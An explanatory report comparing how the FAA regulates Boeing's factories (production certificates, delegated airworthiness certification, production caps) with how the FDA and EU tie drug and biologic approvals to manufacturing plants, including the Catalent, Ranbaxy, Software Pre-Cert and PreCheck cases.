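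The FAA also learned of about 63% of nearly 1,100 violations in those years from Boeing itself, through a program that spares companies fines for prompt reports. The program is useful when a company knows what has gone wrong, but Boeing had no records from which anyone could have disclosed the door plug's missing bolts.

The 787 is the clearest example of a production certificate that lacked supporting evidence. Boeing requires its suppliers to perform a first article inspection, which checks parts from the first production run against every design requirement. If a part fails, the supplier must correct the process and inspect again. The FAA approved the 787's design in 2011 and cleared the first airplane for delivery that September. At that point, Boeing could document a successful first article inspection for only one section of the fuselage. One supplier made 534 sections before performing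 its first such inspection.

Years later, Boeing and its suppliers reported unacceptably large gaps where fuselage sections met, along with other errors. Only one of the seven sections had passed its first article inspection, and it was the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections prevent errors, but the result is what one would expect if they do. The FAA did not require its own inspectors to review the inspection records, and its manager for 787 production did not know they were incomplete.

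DOT OIG warned about weak oversight of suppliers in 2008, and the FAA and Boeing repeated the warning in a joint review in 2014. In 2024 the FAA still had no complete list of the companies that make parts for Boeing. The FAA accepted all 16 of DOT OIG's recommendations.

### The limits on Boeing and how they ended

The FAA's two main sanctions against Boeing's factories were taking away the company's power to issue airworthiness certificates and limiting how fast it could build the MAX.

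| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Took over airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| February 2022 | Took over airworthiness certificates for the 787 |
| January 2024 | Refused any increase in MAX production, which held Boeing to 38 a month |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAXs and 787s in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Allowed 42 MAXs a month |
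| May 2026 | Supported an increase to 47 a month |
| July 2026 | Returned full authority to issue airworthiness certificates for both types |

Insinna, Shepardson and Barrington (2024), in *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*, called the limit an unprecedented intervention in production schedules. Boeing had been planning to grow quickly. Its schedule for suppliers called for 42 airplanes a month in February 2024 and 57.7 by October 2025, according to Oman Observer's *FAA bars Boeing from increasing MAX output but ends partial grounding*, although Boeing's own pace could lag behind that schedule.

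The cap limited output for only part of that time. Yamat and Funk report that production fell well below 38 a month in 2024 because of investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the cap in the second quarter of 2025, and the FAA raised it that October.

The cap may have mattered more as a condition on growth. To raise production to 42, Boeing had to meet safety guidelines and performance goals it had set with the FAA, and FAA inspectors reviewed its production lines. The move to 47 followed another joint review, according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026).

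It is less clear whether 47 a month is a formal limit. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA expects Boeing MAX 7 to be certified this summer*, writes that the FAA supported Boeing's decision to go to 47, and treats the cap as having ended in October 2025. Yamat and Funk describe the October decision as raising the monthly limit to 42. Boeing has not reached 47, and CNA's *Boeing will not reach 737 production target until early 2027* (2026) reports that the company has not been able to make wings fast enough. In the autumn of 2026 Boeing was still building about 42 a month, according to Head Topics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*.

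Boeing was therefore ending 2026 with full authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX and 787 and with approval for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, but it was producing aircraft at a lower rate than the FAA had supported. It now aims to build 52 MAXs a month in the second half of 2027. To do that, it must first get a new assembly line in Everett, Washington, certified, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026).

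The signs that Boeing's factories have improved come from Boeing itself. The company reports 40% less rework in final assembly since the start of 2025. It says it has also halved the work that employees finish outside its assigned place on the line, and that it now has common rules for when an airplane may move to the next station, which each team decided for itself before 2024.

### The alternating-weeks comparison

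The FAA had tried before to return Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. In August 2023, after FAA staff had performed more than 900 final inspections, officials began a request to do so. The official who drafted it said quality had steadily improved.

DOT OIG analyzed the same official's 737 data and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more problems per airplane between December 2020 and July 2023. Inspectors may have become better at finding problems, but the data did not support the claim that airplanes were improving. The FAA said it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them for the auditors. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out.

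The auditors asked for specific, measurable criteria, and the FAA next tried comparing its own certification with Boeing's. From September 29, 2025, Boeing's staff and FAA staff issued airworthiness certificates for some airplanes in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks. On this basis, it returned full authority to Boeing.

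One strength of the comparison is that both groups worked in the same months on the output of the same factories, so a general improvement at Boeing could not by itself favor either group. But the announcement includes no counts and sets no limit on how much the results could differ and still be called comparable. It also does not define a finding, and the meaning of the result depends on who recorded the findings.

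If Boeing and the FAA each recorded the faults they caught, similar counts would suggest that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the FAA's, provided that the airplanes were alike. If FAA inspectors recorded the faults in both sets of weeks, similar counts would mainly show that the factory's quality stayed the same from week to week, as expected. They would not show how Boeing's staff behave when they hold the authority.

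Even on the more favorable reading, the comparison leaves out the faults that matter most. An inspector who misses a fault produces no finding, and serious misses should be rare. Suppose that Boeing's staff overlooked a dangerous fault in one airplane in 500 and the FAA's staff in one in 1,000. If Boeing built 42 MAXs a month for eight months and each side certified half of them, each would have certified 168. The chance that neither side let a dangerous fault through would be

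$$0.998^{168}\times 0.999^{168}\approx 0.60$$

Both sides would have a clean record in three trials out of five, even though Boeing's staff were twice as likely to miss the fault.

Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was watching and that the company's authority depended on the result. FAA managers told DOT OIG that company pressure on inspectors is most likely at the final inspection, the last step before Boeing can deliver the airplane. A trial under close supervision, while the FAA was putting more inspectors on the factory floor, is a poor test of what happens once the FAA is watching less closely.

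Matching the FAA's inspections is also a low standard, since FAA inspectors had passed the Alaska airplane. In a stronger test, FAA inspectors would have rechecked a random sample of airplanes that Boeing's staff had cleared, without telling those staff which ones, and then published what each side had missed.

The FAA's better argument for returning the authority was that issuing fewer certificates would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. An inspector on the factory floor in September 2023 might have seen workers close the door plug without its bolts, which the person who signed the certificate weeks later could not see. This argument holds even if Boeing's staff are slightly worse than the FAA's at final inspections, as long as the FAA moves its inspectors to the assembly stages.

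### What the production certificate made possible

The FAA could ground airplanes without acting on Boeing's production certificate. The day after the blowout, it grounded about 171 Boeing 737-9s with an emergency airworthiness directive, and it let them fly again once airlines had inspected each one and corrected any faults. It could also take back the issuing of airworthiness certificates without acting on the production certificate, because Boeing issued them under authority the FAA had delegated.

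The type certificate let the FAA control the airplane's design, but the design already required the bolts that were missing from the Alaska airplane. The FAA had to change how Boeing's employees worked. Because Boeing held a production certificate, the agency could audit the factory against the 15 elements of a quality system and cite the company for a badly run process even when the finished airplane was sound. It could also hold Boeing responsible for its suppliers, and in February 2024 it used its authority to demand a corrective plan for the whole organization. Its refusal to let production grow was also a judgment about the factory. If Boeing had held only a type certificate, the FAA would have had to inspect every airplane, and the Alaska airplane shows how little a final inspection can find.

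The FAA had to know where to use these powers before they could help. It could legally have made Boeing fix its handling of removed parts before the accident, and the NTSB found that the problem was already recurring by then. But FAA inspectors had no reliable way to recognize when violations were similar, so they kept closing cases one at a time.

The FAA's strongest power, to suspend or revoke the production certificate, was also hard to use. Using it would have stopped Boeing's factories, and even the freeze on production growth disrupted the plans of airlines and suppliers around the world. In May 2026 Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, told Reuters, "It’s important for the country that Boeing is successful." Boeing's managers know that a regulator that believes this will be slow to halt the company's production.

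Fines added little to Boeing's incentive to build its airplanes correctly. The FAA sought $3.1 million from the company over a series of alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, a period that includes the door plug blowout. Reworking nonconforming 787s cost more than $5.8 billion, and even that much larger financial incentive had not been enough.

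## How is a drug's approval tied to the factory that makes it?

For most drugs, the FDA judges the factory while deciding whether to approve the drug, and the approval covers the drug as made at the sites named in the application. The FDA issues no separate factory license for these drugs, whereas a company that wants to build airliners in quantity needs a production certificate. Until the 1990s, makers of biologics (medicines from living sources, such as vaccines and antibodies) did need a separate establishment license.

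### What the FDA has instead of a factory license

A plant that makes drugs for the U.S. market must register with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice rules and let inspectors in. In July 2026 the FDA proposed letting a network of small manufacturing units register as one establishment, according to Mondaq's *Root Causes* (2026). The units would have to be equivalent in design and operation, and a single quality unit would have to oversee them all.

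Federal law lets the FDA approve a new drug, or a generic copy of an old one, only if the methods, facilities and controls for making it are adequate to preserve its identity, strength, quality and purity. The applicant may not own any of the plants named in its application, because many drug companies hire contract manufacturers, which work for several customers at once.

A plant that passes for one drug does not get a license to make the next. The FDA does, however, group products made in similar ways into profile classes and record whether each plant is acceptable for each class. These ratings resemble the production limitation record that lists what an aircraft factory may build, but they are only the FDA's own working records. A plant with good ratings still cannot make a new prescription drug for sale until the FDA approves an application that names the plant.

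### The preapproval inspection

Until the late 1980s, the FDA largely trusted companies to submit accurate data. Then investigators discovered that some generic drug makers had falsified theirs. Some had tested the brand-name drug and submitted the results as those of their own copy. Several FDA employees had also taken illegal payments from companies. The agency responded by starting preapproval inspections, factory inspections tied to one pending application. David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990, said, "The honor system is out the window." This is why inspectors check whether the company has told the truth as well as whether the plant can make the drug.

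The FDA does not inspect every plant before approving a drug. The FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), its current instructions to staff, took effect on August 10, 2026, and covers new drugs and generics. Biologics have a separate program. For each application, a team of reviewers considers whether the plant has done this kind of work before, how it did in earlier inspections, and whether its products have led to recalls or complaints. The team also considers how complex the drug is and whether anything in the application looks unreliable. It normally decides within 60 days whether to ask for an inspection. A plant with a long, clean record of making ordinary tablets may not need an inspection for another tablet, but a plant about to fill its first sterile vials probably will.

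Sometimes the FDA can answer its questions without a visit. It can demand records, examine the plant remotely if the company agrees, or use a report from a foreign regulator it trusts.

If inspectors do visit, they work toward the same four objectives as before, but GMP Publishing's *FDA* (2026) notes that the FDA has divided readiness into five parts and made only some of them compulsory.

| Objective | What inspectors check | When they check it |
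|---|---|---|
| Readiness: lessons from development | Whether the company understood and dealt with failures and changes while developing the drug | Every inspection |
| Readiness: materials | Whether it samples and tests materials properly and vets its suppliers | If there are signs of risk |
| Readiness: contamination | Whether the building and equipment protect this drug and the plant's other drugs from each other | If there are signs of risk, such as a new building |
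| Readiness: procedures | Whether it can release batches, manage changes and investigate failures and complaints | If there are signs of risk, such as a changed quality system |
| Readiness: the process | Whether data justify the planned commercial process | Every inspection |
| Conformity to the application | Whether the plant's methods and records match what the company told the FDA | Every inspection |
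| Data integrity | Whether raw data support the figures in the application | Every inspection |
| Commitment to quality | Whether managers support and oversee sound drug development | The first inspection, then periodically and after major changes in management, ownership structure or the quality system |

To check conformity, inspectors compare the records of the batches used in clinical trials with the process the plant will use to make the drug for sale. For a generic, they look closely at the biobatch, which the company used to show that the body absorbs its copy as it absorbs the original. If the company made that batch by a different process, the absorption study may be weak evidence about the tablets sold in pharmacies.

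To check data integrity, inspectors choose some of the figures in the application and trace them back to the laboratory's instruments and notebooks. Accurate figures can still mislead if, for example, a company reports five passing results and leaves out a sixth that failed. Inspectors therefore review the whole sequence of tests and compare the amount of ingredient the plant received with the amount it used. They also look for falsely dated results, and for output that seems beyond the plant's capability, which may mean that an undisclosed "shadow factory" made the drug.

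Inspectors come closest to judging the organization itself under the commitment objective, but they may not cite a company for weak commitment unless they can link it to a GMP violation. The FDA mostly uses their findings to decide which plants to inspect later.

After the inspection, FDA staff recommend either approving the application or withholding approval. Grounds for withholding include misrepresented data, large differences between the trial batches and the commercial process, inability to make the drug, and refusal of an inspection. Staff cannot recommend withholding approval only because the company has not finished validating its process at commercial scale, although sterile processes need validation data before approval. The FDA can therefore approve an ordinary tablet before the company has shown that the plant can reliably make it in full-sized batches. The company must show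 this before it distributes the drug, but FDA inspectors might not examine the evidence until a later visit.

### How a failed plant blocks a sound drug

In September 2025 the FDA refused to approve apitegromab, an antibody for spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles. Its developer, Scholar Rock (2025), said the refusal followed a routine inspection of Catalent Indiana, a contract vial-filling plant that Novo Nordisk bought in 2024. The company said the inspectors' findings were not specific to apitegromab and that the FDA raised no other obstacle to approval.

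A routine inspection can have this effect because the FDA uses it to judge the whole plant. The FDA's *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017) divides a plant's work into six systems:

- quality
- facilities and equipment
- materials
- production
- packaging and labeling
- laboratory control

Inspectors examine the quality system and at least one other system, and if any system is out of control, they treat the whole plant as out of control, because its products share these systems. A plant that fails to investigate contamination on one filling line would probably fail to investigate it on another. If the FDA sends a warning letter after a routine inspection, it should rate the plant unacceptable for every profile class. If an inspection may lead to official action, inspectors must alert the staff who review drug applications within two days of closing it, before any warning letter is sent.

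The Catalent findings led to a warning letter in November 2025, according to Fierce Pharma's *Scholar Rock ditches Novo's legacy Catalent plant in FDA refiling* (2026). When Scholar Rock applied again in March, it named both Catalent and a second American plant (Scholar Rock, 2026). The FDA reinspected Catalent in April and again found problems that called for official action. Scholar Rock learned of this on August 7 and, with the FDA's guidance, removed Catalent from the application (Scholar Rock, 2026). The FDA approved the drug on September 11 (BioSpace, *Scholar Rock secures first FDA approval for muscle-targeting rare disease drug*). In the main trial, patients on the drug had gained 2.2 points more on a scale of motor function than patients on a placebo.

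The new application mainly added a standard safety update to the clinical evidence, but the plant had changed. Patients waited almost a year longer for the drug, and nobody can tell how many of Catalent's vials, if any, would have harmed them.

Problems at one contract plant can delay unrelated drugs from several companies. Regeneron also received refusals because of the Indiana plant and is working with other contract fillers to win approval for a prefilled syringe of an eye drug, according to BioSpace's *Scholar Rock rejigs approval filing after FDA flags violations at Novo plant*. A company can protect itself by naming two plants, as Scholar Rock did, but it has to pay to qualify both.

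Similar refusals continued through the summer of 2026. In July the FDA refused Elevar Therapeutics' liver cancer treatment for the third time, again over a plant inspection (RTTNews, *Back To The Drawing Board*, 2026). The FDA had also cited GMP problems in its first refusal, in 2024. In August it turned down Xspray Pharma's leukemia drug over concerns about the drug's manufacturer, less than a year after rejecting an earlier resubmission (Kansteiner, *Xspray's Dasynoc approval bid foiled again by FDA's manufacturer concerns*, 2026).

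There is no reliable count of how often factory problems lead the FDA to refuse a drug. The FDA published more than 200 refusal letters ("complete response letters") from 2020 to 2024. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* found that 74% of 202 letters cited quality or manufacturing. This category can include problems beyond those found in factory inspections, such as a poor test method or too little data on how long the drug keeps. The letters also covered only applications that the FDA later approved. A company can replace a plant and try again, but a drug that does not work usually never wins approval, so its letter would be missing from the sample. The share for all refusals is therefore probably lower than 74%.

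The trend is clearer for biologics. Citeline's *Facility Deficiencies Drive Rising CRL Rates For CDER Biologics* reports an FDA analysis that found plant inspection problems were the fastest-growing factor in the recent rise in refusals. The analysis attributed this partly to the limits of inspecting for a single product at contract plants that make many. Better data may be slow to arrive. Liu (2026) reported in November, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the agency seemed to have stopped publishing its refusal letters.

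The FDA also wants to find plant problems earlier. In August 2026 it proposed meeting applicants three to six months before they apply to discuss their plants, and holding further meetings after an inspection finds problems that could lead it to refuse approval. According to Mondaq, the meetings would be among the agency's commitments for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 in return for industry fees.

### From inspection findings to a court order

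Refusing a new drug does nothing about the drugs a plant already sells. For those, the FDA has a series of increasingly severe measures, although it can skip steps:

1. **Inspection findings.** At the end of a visit, inspectors give the company a list of problems on a document called Form 483, and the company can respond. The FDA then classifies the inspection as needing no action, voluntary action or official action, normally within 90 days.
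2. **Warning letter.** The FDA tells the company which rules it has broken and asks how it will correct the problems. The letter imposes no fine and closes no plant, but it can hold up new approvals at every plant it covers.
3. **Import alert.** FDA staff at the border can detain a foreign plant's drugs without examining each shipment.
4. **Consent decree.** The company agrees to a court order, which typically stops production until an outside expert certifies the plant and the FDA accepts the result. A company that breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

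The FDA tells its staff that they can bring a good manufacturing practice (GMP) case even when a plant's samples pass testing, if inspectors have documented the plant's failures well. Curia, which makes drug ingredients in New York, recently received a warning letter about its records. Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026) reports that the company judged its batches without accounting for all of its equipment's test results.

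The FDA can act more quickly against a foreign plant than an American one, because it can issue an import alert without a court order. Federal law lets it refuse an import that merely appears to violate the rules.

### Applicants that submit false data

Inspections and samples are of limited use if the company has invented its records. In 1991, after the generic drug scandal, the FDA adopted what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy. If a company has shown a pattern of submitting false data or similar misconduct, the agency can stop reviewing the scientific merits of its applications until someone establishes which data are reliable. The company normally has to identify the people responsible, hire outside auditors and carry out a plan to prevent a repeat. Under the 2026 instructions, inspectors who find false data for one drug should consider checking the plant's other drugs, and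 they may recommend using the policy if they find a broader pattern.

The best-known case is Ranbaxy, an Indian company that sold generic drugs in the United States. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, reported the company to the FDA in 2005. In September 2008 the FDA sent two warning letters about Ranbaxy's plants at Dewas and Paonta Sahib and issued an import alert covering more than 30 generic drugs made there. It exempted ganciclovir capsules, an antiviral, because Ranbaxy was the only supplier. The agency said at the time that it had no evidence that the company's drugs were defective.

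In February 2009 the FDA applied its integrity policy to Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant after finding false data in both pending and approved applications. A consent decree in January 2012 barred several Ranbaxy plants from making drugs for the U.S. market until they met American standards, and required the company to correct its past applications. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

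One admitted fraud concerned stability tests, which a company repeats over months to learn how long a drug keeps. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported to the FDA, and others on the same day or within a few days of each other when they were supposed to be months apart. Testing a tablet from the pharmacy would not have exposed any of this.

The case also shows how narrowly the FDA can apply its judgment of a company. The integrity policy covered applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib, so Ranbaxy could still win approvals through other plants. In November 2011 the FDA approved its generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which a Ranbaxy subsidiary made in New Jersey. This was fair to the New Jersey workers, who had not falsified the Indian data. But both plants belonged to the same parent company, which held no FDA license that the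 agency could restrict.

### Changing the factory after approval

Because the approval covers how and where a company makes a drug, the company cannot freely change either. The FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2022) refers to "established conditions", the legally binding details considered necessary to ensure quality. To change one of them, a company has to use one of four routes, depending on how likely the change is to harm the drug:

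| Route | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | Wait for the FDA's approval before selling drugs made under the change | Moving production to a plant that the FDA has never inspected for that kind of work |
| Notice with a waiting period | Notify the FDA and wait 30 days before selling them | Moving ordinary tablets to a plant that has passed an inspection for that kind of work |
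| Immediate notice | Notify the FDA and start selling them at once | Adding a test that gives more assurance of quality |
| Annual report | Make the change and include it in the next yearly report | Moving the outer packaging to another site |

During the 30 days, the FDA can tell the company that the change needs prior approval after all. If the agency rejects a change a company has already made, it can order the company to stop distributing the affected drugs.

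Moving production of ordinary tablets to a new plant can be a major or a moderate change, depending on the plant's inspection record, so the FDA's judgment of a factory affects how closely it reviews a change to a product. Applicants can also propose their own list of established conditions and how they will report changes to each. When they do, the FDA considers whether the plant manages changes well, so a company with a strong quality system may be able to make more changes without waiting for permission.

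If a company's only contract plant fails, the company cannot immediately move production to another, even if the formula is identical. It has to show that the new plant can make the same drug, and it may have to wait for approval.

### Europe's two authorizations

The European Union separates the two judgments that the FDA combines. A medicine needs a marketing authorization from either the European Commission, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), or a national regulator. A plant in the EU also needs a manufacturing authorization from the country where it operates. That country's inspectors first check that the plant has suitable premises, equipment and staff. The authorization specifies the types of medicine and the place of manufacture. If a plant outside the EU makes the medicine, the importer needs an authorization.

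The manufacturing authorization belongs to the company and remains in force between products. If the plant deteriorates, the regulator can suspend or revoke the authorization without going to court, which can stop the plant's work on every medicine the authorization covers. In the United States, the FDA would have to rely on the measures described above.

EU law also makes one person answerable for each batch. Every holder of a manufacturing authorization must have at least one Qualified Person, whose education and practical experience meet legal standards. Before a batch goes on sale, this person must certify that the plant made and checked it as the law and the marketing authorization require. The certificate connects the two authorizations, since a good plant can still make a batch that departs from the approved product. An American drug maker must have a quality control unit with the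 authority to reject a batch, but the law does not require a named individual with comparable professional status.

Qualified Persons face much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who issue airworthiness certificates. A European country can suspend Qualified Persons who neglect their duties, which gives them a personal reason to reject a bad batch. But they depend on the plant's records, and could unknowingly certify a bad batch if someone had falsified the tests.

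Even with two authorizations, a medicine is tied to its factory, because a European marketing application also has to name the plants. After the FDA's second bad finding at Catalent Indiana, Scholar Rock had to discuss with the EMA how to include its other plant in the European application, and analysts at BMO Capital Markets expected a mild delay in Europe too.

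## What happened when regulators merged the two licenses or relied on the firm alone?

The United States used to license the product and the factory separately for biologic medicines, until the FDA merged the two licenses in the 1990s. In 2017 the agency began testing whether it could appraise software developers and then review less of their software. Since 2025 it has been setting up a program to review new drug factories before anyone applies to sell the drugs they will make.

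### Two biologics licenses become one

In 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died of tetanus from contaminated diphtheria antitoxin, which the city's health department had made from the blood of an infected horse. Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act of 1902, which let companies sell vaccines, serums and similar products across state lines only if they made them in a federally licensed establishment. Licensing the establishment made sense because nobody could then determine exactly what a serum contained.

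The FDA later required two applications for each biologic, a product license application and an establishment license application. FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999), the rule that ended this system, explains that a licensed factory still needed a supplement to its license for each new product, so even under this system the factory's license depended partly on what it made.

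The FDA first dropped the establishment application in *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996), for four groups of products: therapeutic recombinant DNA products, monoclonal antibodies for use in the body, therapeutic DNA plasmids (small rings of DNA) and synthetic peptides of up to 40 amino acids. The agency reasoned that laboratories could now analyze these medicines much more rigorously, so tests on the finished product were more informative. It had originally proposed to exempt any "well-characterized" product, but it could not define that term clearly enough and listed the groups instead.

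The FDA kept the establishment application for vaccines because healthy people take them. It also kept the application for blood products because tests on the finished product may miss an infection. A blood bank can test only for infections it knows about, so it depends more on how its staff choose donors and handle the blood.

The 1996 rule also changed who needed a license. Until then, each contract plant that did a significant part of the manufacturing needed its own. Afterwards, a company could hold the license for a biologic without owning any of the plants, as long as it took responsibility for meeting the product and establishment standards. The FDA refused the antibody apitegromab because of problems at Catalent Indiana. Under the old rules, Catalent would probably have needed its own license to fill the vials, and the FDA could have acted against that license. Now the plant must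 follow GMP rules, but the FDA makes its licensing decisions on each customer's application.

### What the single application kept

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 required a single biologics license, for which a company files one application. To grant it, the FDA must still find both that the product is "safe, pure, and potent" and that the facility meets standards designed to ensure that the product stays that way.

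The 1999 rule applied the single application to all biologics, including vaccines and blood. Much of what FDA staff used to read in the establishment application became something for investigators to check at the factory during a preapproval inspection. For blood products, the FDA divided the information like this:

| Information about the company | Where the FDA reviews it |
|---|---|
| Addresses of all manufacturing locations | Application |
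| Operating procedures, contracts and the physical plant | Application |
| Management structure and quality assurance | Application |
| Floor plans, heating and ventilation | At the site |
| Résumés of physicians and managers | At the site |
| Supervisors' qualifications and how many people they supervise | At the site |
| Housekeeping, pest control and lighting | At the site |
| How the company keeps its records | At the site |

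One commenter objected that the FDA was asking for some of the application information for the first time. The agency replied that poor management oversight and quality assurance had recently led blood firms to break the rules and to significant enforcement action, so it wanted to see how a company was organized before granting the license. It could leave ventilation to an investigator, who can judge it better on a visit than on paper.

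The clearest reduction in paperwork came when a company changed its process. For example, a blood company that changed how it irradiated four products at three locations would have had to file 12 supplements under the old system, one for each product at each location. Under the new system it could describe the whole change in one supplement, though it still had to include the data for every product and location. The FDA expected a smaller reduction for new applications, about 10%, because companies still had to submit most of the information.

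The merger happened in two stages, which made it possible to compare the systems. Between 1996 and 1999, the four groups of biotechnology products needed one application while vaccines and blood still needed two. When the FDA extended the merger in 1999, it cited the new law and the reduction in paperwork, but did not compare the safety records of the two sets of products. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret, since the FDA had chosen the four groups partly because they were easier to test.

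The FDA can still revoke a biologics license if the establishment fails to meet the standards, even if nobody has found a fault in the product. But the license now covers particular products, so a bad factory that makes medicines for five companies may put five licenses at risk, none of which it holds.

### Precertifying software developers

The FDA's Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, tried to put more weight on evaluating the firm. It covered medical software that isn't part of a hardware device, such as an app that detects an irregular heartbeat. According to the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), developers revise such software every few weeks or months, while makers of physical devices change their products every few months to years. If the FDA had to review each revision, patients could wait longer for the review than the developer took to write the code.

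The program had four parts:

1. In an "excellence appraisal", the FDA or an accredited outside body would judge the developer on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture.
2. The FDA would then use the appraisal and the risk of each product to decide how much review the product needed before sale. A low-risk product from a precertified firm might need none.
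3. Riskier products would get a shorter review than usual.
4. After launch, the developer would collect data on how its products performed and share them with the FDA.

A company could choose which business unit to put forward. The FDA allowed this because culture and procedures can vary a lot within a large company, but the choice would also let a company present its best unit. The FDA might reappraise a unit after a merger, a major restructuring or repeated safety problems.

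More than 100 companies applied and the FDA chose nine, including Apple and Fitbit, according to Applied Clinical Trials. It limited the number to nine because a paperwork law requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or firms for identical information.

In the first test, FDA staff wrote a mock appraisal summary and cut old applications down to what a shorter review would include. Reviewers with software experience then read both. In mid-2019 the FDA reported that the reviewers generally thought this material was enough to make a decision.

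For the second test, teams of FDA experts spent three or four days appraising each of several volunteer companies. The agency also compared shortened reviews with full reviews of the same products, and every product still went through the ordinary process. The results were less encouraging. FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported that reviewers needed varying amounts of the withheld software information to reach a comparable result. They always needed the documents that connected the clinical evidence to the product's intended use and performance. The agency also had trouble finding ways to measure whether the products benefited patients' health.

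### Why the FDA ended the pilot

The FDA closed its software precertification pilot in September 2022. It concluded in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) that it could not practically run the program under existing law.

Some of the FDA's reasons were legal. It could formally try its approach only through the De Novo process, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market, so few products qualified. Any special conditions it set when approving a pilot device would also have applied to every equivalent device, including those from companies outside the pilot. The FDA also could not make participants provide more information than the law already required. The nine companies volunteered a lot of information, but the agency struggled to combine it into a repeatable method.

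The appraisal results were also not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. FDA staff had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early. They collected 250 performance measures, from customer complaints to how often a company had to withdraw a software update, but never turned these into a passing score.

The FDA also had trouble communicating appraisal findings to reviewers. Medium-length summaries left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not seen an appraisal. The agency concluded that a reviewer should get either a short statement that the firm was precertified, to be accepted without question, or a detailed report to examine in depth. The short statement requires complete trust in the appraisers, while examining the detailed report takes up some of the time that precertification was supposed to save.

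A new law and more practice could perhaps solve these problems. But the FDA also found that appraising the developer could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for riskier and novel ones. It had not yet worked out how to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough.

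The pilot never tested its main assumption, that firms with good development processes make safer software, so it does not show that appraising firms is useless. The FDA listed this assumption as one of the program's premises. To test it, the agency would have had to appraise a range of companies, including weak ones, and then check whether the high scorers' products failed less often. It could not do that with nine volunteer firms and few products.

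Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves another try with more support from Congress. The FDA also wants new legislation, but as an addition to the existing routes to market.

### Reviewing the factory before the drug

FDA PreCheck concerns the timing of the factory review. It follows a May 2025 executive order that directed the agency to make it easier to build drug factories in the United States. The FDA reports that more than half of the medicines distributed in the country are made abroad, and that only 11% of active-ingredient makers are American. The program's main purpose is therefore to secure supply, and any gain in safety would be a side benefit.

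Normally, the FDA examines a new factory when a company applies to sell a drug made there. By then the company has built the factory, and a mistake in the layout is expensive to fix. PreCheck moves part of the examination earlier, in two phases.

In the facility readiness phase, the company gets technical advice from the FDA while designing, building and preparing the plant. It also puts information about the plant in a drug master file, a confidential file held by the FDA that later drug applications can refer to. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Launches Precheck Pilot Program for US Pharma Mfg*, the file can describe the site's layout, operations and quality system.

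In the application submission phase, the company meets the FDA to settle problems before it submits a drug application naming the plant. The agency aims to assess the manufacturing information and carry out inspections faster.

In 1996, replying to a commenter, the FDA had already agreed to keep reviewing and commenting on companies' descriptions of their systems and equipment before an inspection, on request. PreCheck makes this early advice a formal program and gives companies a permanent place to file the information.

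To qualify, a company must be developing a new plant in the United States, and it can enter only one plant. It must commit to submit an application that relies on the plant and to manufacture there for at least three years after the FDA approves the products. Taking part is voluntary, and the FDA does not promise a faster approval or a good inspection result. The company does not receive a license, and each new drug still needs its own approval.

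The FDA began taking requests in February 2026 and received more than 80, according to dpa-AFX's *FDA Selects 7 Companies For Pilot Program To Advance Drug Manufacturing*. On June 29 the FDA (2026) announced the seven it had chosen:

- Amneal, for sterile liquid medicines
- Cellares, for cell-based gene therapies
- Eli Lilly, for active ingredients
- Fujifilm Biotechnologies, for biologics grown in cell culture
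- Kriya Therapeutics, for gene therapies
- Kyowa Kirin, for biologic ingredients for rare diseases
- Regeneron, for biologic ingredients and sterile injections

The agency planned to begin work with them on July 1. As of July 2026 there were no results, and no one will be able to tell whether the early advice helped until a drug from one of these plants reaches the end of its FDA review. Some of the plants may also be too far along to gain much. Fujifilm opened its plant in Holly Springs, North Carolina, in September 2025 (Rivera, 2026, *Fujifilm Biotechnologies selected for FDA PreCheck Pilot Program*), although it is still adding a production line there and doubling the capacity of another part of the plant.

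Drug companies called the program welcome but insufficient, according to BioSpace's *Eli Lilly and Regeneron among 7 companies picked for FDA PreCheck pilot*. One gap is that it excludes existing factories. The FDA hopes to find problems before they delay an approval. Scholar Rock needed this, but the plant that held up its drug was an existing contract plant, so it could not have taken part.

### When a separate filing adds safety

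A separate filing about the factory duplicates work when the regulator already has the same facts or can get better ones by visiting. Most of the blood company's 12 supplements would have repeated the same description of a single change. Sending the FDA a certificate of incorporation with the license application did not make anyone safer.

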